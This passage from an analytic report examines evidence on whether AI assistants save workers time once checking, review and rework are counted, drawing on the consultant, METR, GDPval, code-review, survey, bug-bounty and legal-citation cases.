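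About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well. They invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch, through tasks such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Those without AI took 84 minutes on average to reach the last task, and those with GPT-4 took 61 to 65. The GPT-4 users also completed about 12 per cent more tasks, and graders who did not know who had used AI scored their answers about 32 per cent higher.

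The other consultants got a task that an earlier version of the paper, quoted by MIT Sloan, describes as "designed so that GPT-4 would make an error". The researchers and the firm based it on a business case like those the firm uses in job interviews. The consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given all the material. The researchers tested and revised the task several times to make sure of this.

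| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On average, the two groups with GPT-4 were right 19 percentage points less often than the group without it. They also finished sooner, so whether they were worse off depends on the loss from a wrong recommendation. The group with GPT-4 alone saved about 7 minutes each and made 14 more errors per 100 people. GPT-4 therefore left people in that group better off only if the loss from each error was equivalent to less than about 49 minutes of work. The limit is about 47 minutes for the group that also had training, and a chief executive who backs the wrong brand will lose far more than that.

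Most consultants with GPT-4 still found the right answer. If 84 per cent would have found it unaided, using GPT-4 reduced the number who did by about a sixth among consultants without the training and by nearly three-tenths among those with it. The training raised quality on the shoe tasks but seems to have made people rely on GPT-4 more when it was wrong. However, the difference between the two groups is not quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

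The consultants had no sign, from either the brand task or the quality of the writing, that GPT-4 might lead them to a wrong answer. The task resembled their daily work, and its designers meant it to be about as complex as the shoe tasks. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. They gave wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 about 7 out of 10, compared with about 6 for correct ones written without it.

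This one task shows that access to an AI can make skilled people worse at work in their own field, but not how often that happens, because the researchers looked for a task where it would. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one task is a limitation. The size of the drop also depends on how well the designers hid the decisive details. No consultant did both the shoe tasks and the brand task, so the experiment did not test whether people can decide which tasks in a mixed workload to delegate. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a newer model may well solve the case.

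### Developers who felt faster but were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which involved 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. If they could, they chose when to use it.

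The 246 tasks averaged about two hours each. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none, but they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included making any changes that project reviewers asked for. These projects have strict standards, so few errors would have got through review, and most of the harm from bad AI output would appear as extra time.

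Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would shorten them by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted time savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, and their estimates of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

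The AI's unreliability explains part of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's outputs. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56 per cent often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and wrote the code by hand. Screen recordings show that developers spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 per cent waiting for it. On the 119-minute job, that comes to about 15 minutes, not counting time spent writing prompts. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but the reduction was too small to make up for this.

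Developers who knew when AI would help could have used it only then, and having access to it would not have slowed them down on average. Yet the recordings show that the developers used AI on about 84 per cent of the tasks where it was allowed. Becker and colleagues list this excessive optimism among five likely causes of the slowdown. The 19 per cent slowdown therefore partly reflects the time developers lost by not knowing which tasks suited the AI. They may also have willingly accepted some of it, since several said that working with AI took less effort.

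The developers' familiarity with a task might have helped them choose when to use AI. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and they found AI most useful for things they had never done. One said that a first attempt at using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) would have taken three more hours without it. These comparisons divide a small sample into smaller groups, so they are only suggestive. The main result is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising it to newcomers, small new projects or later AI systems.

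### The follow-up and the tasks that went missing

METR (2026) published results in February from a second trial, which began in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Developers | Time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
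| Ten of the 16, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR writes the middle result as "a speedup of -18%", which means that tasks took 18 per cent less time but is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that gained most from AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by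 hand.

Withholding a few such tasks from a trial can hide most of the benefit. Suppose ten tasks take equally long by hand, and AI shortens eight of them by 4 per cent and the other two by 90 per cent, as in that developer's example. AI then saves 21 per cent of the total time, but if a developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 4 per cent.

Developers who hold back tasks in this way act as if they can predict where AI will succeed. If they are right, they are already using AI selectively, and the trial leaves out the tasks where it helps most. But the first trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. Nobody timed the withheld tasks with and without AI, so the follow-up doesn't show whether the developers had become better judges or were still too optimistic.

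Other problems make the measurements less reliable. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed too. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement, though it believes from conversations with developers that AI was helping them more by early 2026. It is considering shorter, better-paid trials and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from withholding tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

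### GDPval: trying, reviewing and redoing

OpenAI estimated the savings on a much wider range of work by measuring each part of the savings separately and adding the parts up. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The model's success rate is the share of comparisons in which the experts preferred its work.

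A professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task, and an expert needed 109 to review the model's version. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that a person tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it is not good enough. The average time is then

model's time + 109 + (1 − success rate) × 404 minutes.

This is the earlier time formula plus the few minutes the model takes. By the break-even rule, a model saves time only if its success rate is above 109/404, or about 27 per cent.

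| Model | Success rate | Average time, one try | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 min | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 min | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 min | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 min | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than a professional, but after counting the time to review its work and redo it when needed, the professional was only 1.12 times faster, saving 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. GPT-4o succeeded so rarely that trying it took more time than it saved.

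The last column treats the model as a coin-toss assistant and assumes that the person keeps asking until it succeeds. Once GPT-5 has failed a task, another attempt takes about 114 minutes to produce and review, so retrying saves time only if the chance of success is above 28 per cent. About one in three of GPT-5.5's failures on GAIA would succeed on a retry, which is above that threshold, but only one in six of GPT-5's failures on METR's two-hour tasks would. Patwardhan and colleagues point out, however, that a professional would improve the request after each failure and review later attempts faster, which makes retrying more attractive.

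Knowing which tasks suit the model would save more time than the averages suggest. If GPT-5 succeeded on 60 per cent of one half of the tasks and 18 per cent of the other, its overall success rate would still be 39 per cent. A person who tried it only on the first half would save an average of about 64 minutes per task instead of 44, and would do half as much reviewing. Success rates in the study varied between occupations and sectors, and were higher on tasks of under two hours than on longer ones.

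The estimate depends heavily on what counts as good enough. Here, a model's work counted as a failure unless an expert preferred it to a professional's, although many users would accept something slightly worse. When other experts re-rated GPT-5's failures, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 per cent of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, and in 23 per cent the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. If those shares held for all the work that experts did not prefer, about 82 per cent of GPT-5's output would be usable. Trying GPT-5 first would then take about 185 minutes on average, less than half the time needed to do the work by hand.

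However, about 3 per cent of the failures, or nearly 2 per cent of all outputs, were catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every one. If they missed half, and professionals never made such mistakes, the 44-minute saving would disappear if each missed failure wasted more than about two working weeks. Reviewers would probably miss some, since two experts comparing the same work agreed only 71 per cent of the time. But the calculation leaves out the review that a professional's own work would often need, which makes the model look worse than it should.

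The instructions in this study were complete and came with the necessary files, so nobody had to work out what the task was. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length. A user who spends more than 44 minutes collecting files and writing instructions, on top of the preparation they would need to do the job themselves, loses the whole saving.

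Newer models do better on these tasks, but their scores are hard to convert into hours. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gives models web access and other tools, compares their work in pairs without revealing which model produced it, and turns the results into Elo ratings. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with a rating of 1890. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of comparisons. The ratings show which model is better, but they don't measure how often a professional would accept its work, which the break-even rule depends on.

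Review time also limits how much time better models can save. With an 80 per cent success rate and the same 109-minute review, a person would work about twice as fast as by hand. With a perfect model, they would work only 3.7 times as fast, because they would still review every output. A greater speedup requires faster reviews or a reliable way to tell which outputs don't need review.

### Law and medicine

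In law, the effect of AI seems to depend on who uses it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and Schwarcz (2024) in which AI greatly helped the weakest students on law school exams but lowered the results of the strongest. A law firm that gave every lawyer the same tool could therefore raise the average quality of its work while making its best lawyers' work worse. But exams are a poor substitute for practice, because a practising lawyer can look up a doubtful case before relying on it.

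Huang and colleagues illustrated their model with data on chest X-ray readings that include both time and errors. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time but made two more errors in 38 cases. If these figures were exact, using the AI would be worthwhile only if each extra error did less harm than losing the time of about six readings. A missed tumour does far more harm than that, though many of the 14 findings in each case are less serious. One clinician and a difference of two cases are too little data to tell whether the AI caused any extra errors.

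### Why the trials disagree

Most trials report larger gains than METR's. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of studies up to September 2025, reports productivity gains of about 20 to 60 per cent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments. More than 70 per cent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Such tasks make it easy to give the AI everything it needs, whereas METR's developers relied on years of unwritten knowledge about their projects. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor who did not know where to make changes.

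The results of these studies depend on who chooses the tasks as much as on how hard the tasks are. The consultants' results changed from a large gain to a large loss because the researchers chose tasks both within and beyond GPT-4's abilities. In METR's follow-up, the developers withheld some of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. An average from any of these studies applies to another workplace only if that workplace has a similar mix of tasks.

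A worker's skill affects both sides of the break-even rule. Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes for a task and a newcomer needs 180, and each can check the AI's version in 40. To save time, the AI must succeed on about 67 per cent of such tasks for the expert, but only about 22 per cent for the newcomer. This fits the larger slowdown on tasks that METR's developers knew well, and the larger gains among consultants who did worse on the first task. But newcomers may take longer to check and miss more errors. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of small business owners in Kenya in which the stronger ones benefited from AI advice while the weaker ones tended to do worse. Business advice is hard to check, so it may help only people who can already tell good advice from bad.

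Better models also account for some of the differences. In GDPval, with the same tasks and review time, going from GPT-4o to GPT-5 turned a 15 per cent loss of time into an 11 per cent saving. METR's results for ten returning developers suggest a similar change within 2025, although their pay, tools and choice of tasks also changed. A trial's age is therefore a good reason to doubt that its exact result still holds, but a weaker reason to dismiss its findings about people's judgement, because a better model changes which tasks succeed and people still can't see which ones will.

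The studies also differ in how much checking they required. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot that Becker and colleagues cite, developers who wrote a simple web server with AI finished 56 per cent faster. They could see the automatic tests that their code had to pass, so checking took almost no time. The consultants had no such tests, and nobody sent their work back, so those who accepted GPT-4's wrong answer finished early. METR's developers had to satisfy reviewers who could reject their code, and the trial counted the time the developers spent fixing it.

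Whether a trial includes the time spent checking and redoing work can by itself reverse the result. In the worked example with the 40-minute check, a trial would show the assistant saving the full hour if people accepted every output, but slowing them down by 17 per cent on the same tasks if they had to check every output and redo the failures.

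## Records, surveys and case reports from deployed use

The use of AI assistants outside research trials has produced three kinds of evidence. Records, such as the log of changes to a program, show what people did over months or years, but seldom whether the work was right. Surveys can reveal problems that logs don't record, such as an hour spent repairing a colleague's report, but they rely on memory and guesswork. Case reports show how people missed a particular error and who eventually found it, but not how common such errors are, because they leave out correct outputs and errors that nobody noticed.

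### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

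The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The pull requests also got larger. Not all of the increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier months and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated a 1.46-fold increase from AI. This estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

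The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

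The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310. If the earlier percentages apply to early 2025, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with written human comments rose from 39 to about 65.

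The cause was not that reviewers trusted AI's code more than people's. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with signs of AI use had a lower review rate than others, typically by 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when weighted by contributor, so it seems to come from a few very productive people. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of pull requests from contributors the study calls "fleet operators", presumably those who run many agents at once. Even in early 2024, before such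 agents were in use, people had reviewed only about half of these contributors' work.

The company's records show no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature.

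These are weak tests of whether the code was right. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and find it easier to undo the change than to fix the fault. A flaw that leaks data or makes later work harder may never lead to a revert. Bug fixes per developer also rose 2.6-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, and the records don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new. He et al. conclude that they can't rule out a loss of quality.

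The company moved many outputs from the "check" region of confidence to the "use unchecked" region, but the records don't show whether the changes people didn't check were the safer ones.

The earlier cost formula also left out the cost of the assistant's work. At this company, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. The later figure is about $19 per pull request, which is probably less than the cost of half an hour of an engineer's time but more than ten times as much as before. The company is a favourable case because it has unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code. The gain from AI was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones.

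### Why more code has not meant as much more software

A merged pull request is only part of a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with records of their AI use, and compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with agents that work alone.

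The gains shrank at each later stage. Commits rose by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent, and releases (versions published for others to use) by 30 per cent. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use.

They explain this by weak links, the steps that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one makes up for very little of the other. A standard formula for combining two inputs shows how strong the effect is. If AI and human effort count equally at first, and AI's contribution rises by 180 per cent while people's stays the same, output rises by

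(½ × 2.8⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) − 1 ≈ 24 per cent.

Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result is close to the 30 per cent that Demirer and colleagues measured.

The human steps include choosing what to build, agreeing on a design and finding users, as well as checking, so the drop from 180 to 30 per cent doesn't measure how much effort checking takes. Some commits may also be smaller than before, and some may be experiments that nobody meant to release.

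In September 2026, OpenAI reported on tasks that its researchers had given to agents over the previous six months. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half had involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who left such a task unattended until the end of the day would often have found that it had failed. The cost of checking, v, therefore has to include this supervision as well as the final review.

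In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If each hour of agent work needed ten minutes of human attention, supervision would take about half of a researcher's day. Some agent work, such as watching a training run, needs much less attention.

These are OpenAI's figures about its own product, and it used an AI classifier to identify which tasks had succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which is reasonable when estimating a success rate but removes the cases where a user would have had the most trouble telling whether the work was right.

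### Doctors' replies and customers' questions

Health records can show how long a person spends on an AI's draft. At UC San Diego Health, an AI drafted replies to patients' messages, which doctors could edit, send or ignore. Tai-Seale and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024 that doctors with the drafts spent about 22 per cent more time reading and wrote replies that were about 18 per cent longer, with no significant change in the time they took to reply. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians used about a fifth of the drafts and saved no measurable time, but reported feeling less burdened by their work.

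The break-even rule explains why a fairly good draft saved so little time. A doctor can often answer a message in a minute or two, and reading the draft and checking it against the patient's record takes a large part of that. At a usage rate of 20 per cent, drafts save time only if reading one takes less than a fifth as long as writing a reply. Clinicians may still value a draft as a kinder or fuller starting point, which the time records don't capture. Both studies used models that are now old, and better drafts would raise the usage rate more than they would reduce reading time.

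In customer service, companies can avoid checking every answer by having the assistant take the easy questions and pass the rest to staff. The payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its assistant had handled two thirds of its chats in its first month. It said customers now finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 per cent. In 2025, its chief executive said putting costs first had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again.

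The comparison of 2 minutes with 11 is weak evidence of how much faster the assistant is, because the two averages are for different sets of questions. Suppose that staff take 5 minutes each on 60 out of 100 questions and 20 minutes each on the other 40, an average of 11 minutes. If the assistant takes over the 60 easy questions and also spends 5 minutes on each, its average will be less than half the old one, even though it is no faster than the staff were. The staff's average will rise to 20 minutes, although nobody works more slowly. The fall in repeat enquiries is better evidence, since customers who get a wrong answer will often come back. But some will give up or act on the answer, and Klarna would still record their enquiries as resolved.

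### What workers say about checking and repair

Surveys are the main source on errors that pass from one worker to another. In September 2025, Niederhoffer and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* on a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab. The survey covered "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Forty per cent of respondents said they had received some in the previous month. These recipients estimated that they spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each instance.

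From these answers and the employees' salaries, Niederhoffer and colleagues calculated a cost of $186 a month for each person affected. At $40 an hour, that is two or three instances a month. The sender may well count the same document as time saved. For example, a worker who uses AI to write a report in 10 minutes instead of an hour would record a gain of 50 minutes, even if a colleague then loses nearly two hours on it.

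The figures are rough. Recipients had to guess whether AI had written the work, and people tend to blame AI for bad writing that a colleague produced without it. Recipients also estimated the repair time from memory, and the developers in METR's trial were badly wrong about their own time savings. The survey did not weigh the losses against the benefits of AI-assisted work that was good enough to go unnoticed. BetterUp sells services to employers and gains from attention to problems at work, although it doesn't sell the assistants.

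Software developers describe a similar problem. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66 per cent of those who answered the question named AI answers that are "almost right, but not quite" among their frustrations, and 45 per cent said that debugging AI-written code takes more time. The fault in an almost-right answer is quick to repair but takes longer to find than one in a plainly wrong answer. Most developers evidently think the help is worth this trouble, since over 70 per cent use AI every day, according to the 2026 edition of the survey, as cited by He and colleagues.

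Anthropic's interview study, published in 2026, was much larger, with about 81,000 participants. They mentioned unreliability more often than any other worry. All were users of Anthropic's own assistant who chose to be interviewed by an AI, so they don't represent workers or the public. People who had given up on AI because of its errors would mostly be missing. The finding is believable because a company has little reason to exaggerate its product's unreliability, but it doesn't show that the error rate is high. People may worry most about errors because they can't tell how many they have missed.

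### When the recipient pays for the check

In a bug bounty, a company or project pays outsiders who report security flaws in its software, so one person produces the output and another has to check it. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000, an AI-written one costs the sender $1, and one in 200 is valid. The sender receives $5 on average for each dollar spent, without needing to know which reports are good. If each report takes an hour to check, the recipient spends an average of 200 hours to find one real flaw. When a plausible report took a person a day to write, hardly anyone had time to send 200 guesses.

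Google paused most of its open-source bug bounty on 1 October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that a surge of invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers. Google said "the vast majority" of the automated reports were not valid, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*. The pause covers flaws in Google's open-source products, but Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and may take some product reports through another scheme. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

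Google had already tried to make senders do more of the checking. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), it began asking for stronger proof in March because many AI-generated reports invented the way to trigger a flaw or described bugs that hardly affected security. Senders could, for example, reproduce the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic testing service for open-source software. Requiring such proof is a good remedy in principle, since the sender does the work and the recipient can confirm it quickly, but the programme closed anyway. Google had paid reviewers to catch the invalid reports, and honest researchers who find real flaws can no longer submit them to the programme.

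The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, had the same problem earlier, with far fewer people. ITPro reports that they once received seven AI-generated reports in 16 hours. LWN, a news site on open-source software, describes the measures that lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg tried. He made senders declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that payments would stop at the end of January.

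The results surprised the maintainers. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg says that the junk had stopped, although almost every report now involved AI. The share of reports that described a confirmed vulnerability was back to 15 or 16 per cent, about the level before AI. The random guesses may have stopped because senders had little to gain without a payment. Better models may also be the reason, since the tools improved in the same months. Google's experience in October favours the payment explanation, because its senders had access to the same models and could still earn money. But Google's scheme covers many projects and may attract different people.

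The team's workload did not fall when the reports improved. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg's account from May, when more than one report a day was arriving, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were long, detailed and credible, so the team could not dismiss them at a glance, and valid ones also needed a fix. Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

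At a success rate of about 15 per cent, the team checks six or seven reports for each vulnerability it finds. At one report a day, that is roughly one vulnerability a week. The rate is low but useful, since an attacker could use any of those flaws against curl's users. The reports resemble the output of Alexander's box of hypotheses, except that the tests are done by volunteers who didn't press the button and who receive little of the value.

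The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for the month of July. Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that they felt relief within days and caught up on code they had neglected, and that no paying customer complained. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause at the expense of curl's users, though he thought it unlikely.

### Errors that outsiders caught

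Courts have a similar problem, although the cause is often that nobody checked the AI's output. On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the world's most profitable law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. According to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026), the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed some authorities and cited a case that did not exist. The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.

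Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote in its letter of apology to the judge that a senior partner had learned of the errors on the Thursday evening, a week after the filing. The firm corrected the motion and, according to Legal Cheek, reviewed its other filings in the case again. Its rules already required lawyers to verify all AI output. Checking whether a case exists takes minutes, so v was tiny compared with the possible loss, and under the cost formula nobody should skip this check. The failure fits the unchecked delegation in the model by Huang and colleagues, but nothing public shows why the lawyers skipped the check.

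The opposing lawyers had good reason to read the motion closely, because finding a false citation helped their case. Their client presumably paid for the time. In another New York case, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI-generated citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. They had first tried to collect from him directly, and the judge noted that he had given them the "runaround". Such orders shift the cost of checking to the person who should have paid it, but only after someone else has found the error and spent more time recovering the money.

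Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of a computer system that penalises welfare recipients, and published the review in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would repay the final instalment of its fee. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

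The department bought a review partly to avoid doing the research itself, and it published the review with its errors. An outsider caught them because he knew the field well enough to see that a colleague had never written the book attributed to her. He was not paid for the checking, and the refund went to the department. Without such a reader, a report could have kept its false references permanently. The main difficulty in drawing conclusions from cases like these is that invented references are easy to prove and so become scandals, while an outsider can find little evidence of a wrong judgement based on real references.

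### Where uneven output is worth having

Searching for security flaws is also one of the best examples of worthwhile use. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March 2026 and 167 in April, around the time it started using Anthropic's Mythos model. It fixed 966 in September. These counts don't show what the work cost or how serious the flaws were, and only the timing links the increase to Mythos. Still, a twelvefold rise in six months is hard to explain without better tools for finding flaws.

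Microsoft and curl both receive suggestions that may be wrong, but Microsoft decides how many its tools produce and can stop them when its engineers fall behind. Its engineers know the code and can often test a suspected flaw by running the attack. If the attack fails, they lose some time but no customer is harmed. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes internet traffic, describes similar use in a comment below *High-Quality Chaos*. His team uses AI to look for flaws before outsiders do, and has found some that were more than ten years old. He finds the work exhausting but expects it to save time later by reducing rushed repairs and arguments about whether a bug is a vulnerability.

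AI is much worse at repairing the flaws. In a test by the security company 1Password, reported by TechRadar, 49.3 per cent of AI-written repairs left at least one way to exploit the original flaw. Only 26 per cent were clean, and more than a third of the repairs that might have been acceptable were fragile. Rerunning the original attack shows whether that attack still works, but a reviewer has to understand the code to know whether a different one would. A repair that looks finished may also stop people from checking further. A company could therefore sensibly use AI to search for flaws, even at a low success rate, and still require an expert to read every repair. 1Password also found that repairs improved considerably when the AI had proper background information, so some of the failures came from how people used it.

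The company that He and colleagues studied also made errors tolerable by running its software as an online service, so engineers can undo a bad change centrally without waiting for customers to install anything. Careful review may take more time than catching a misplaced button is worth. But if a change corrupts customers' data, undoing the code doesn't restore what they lost. A company can save reviewers' time by letting through changes that could cause only minor, reversible errors and closely reading those that could do lasting damage. To sort them, it needs to know only what a change can damage, which is often much easier to judge than whether the AI got it right.
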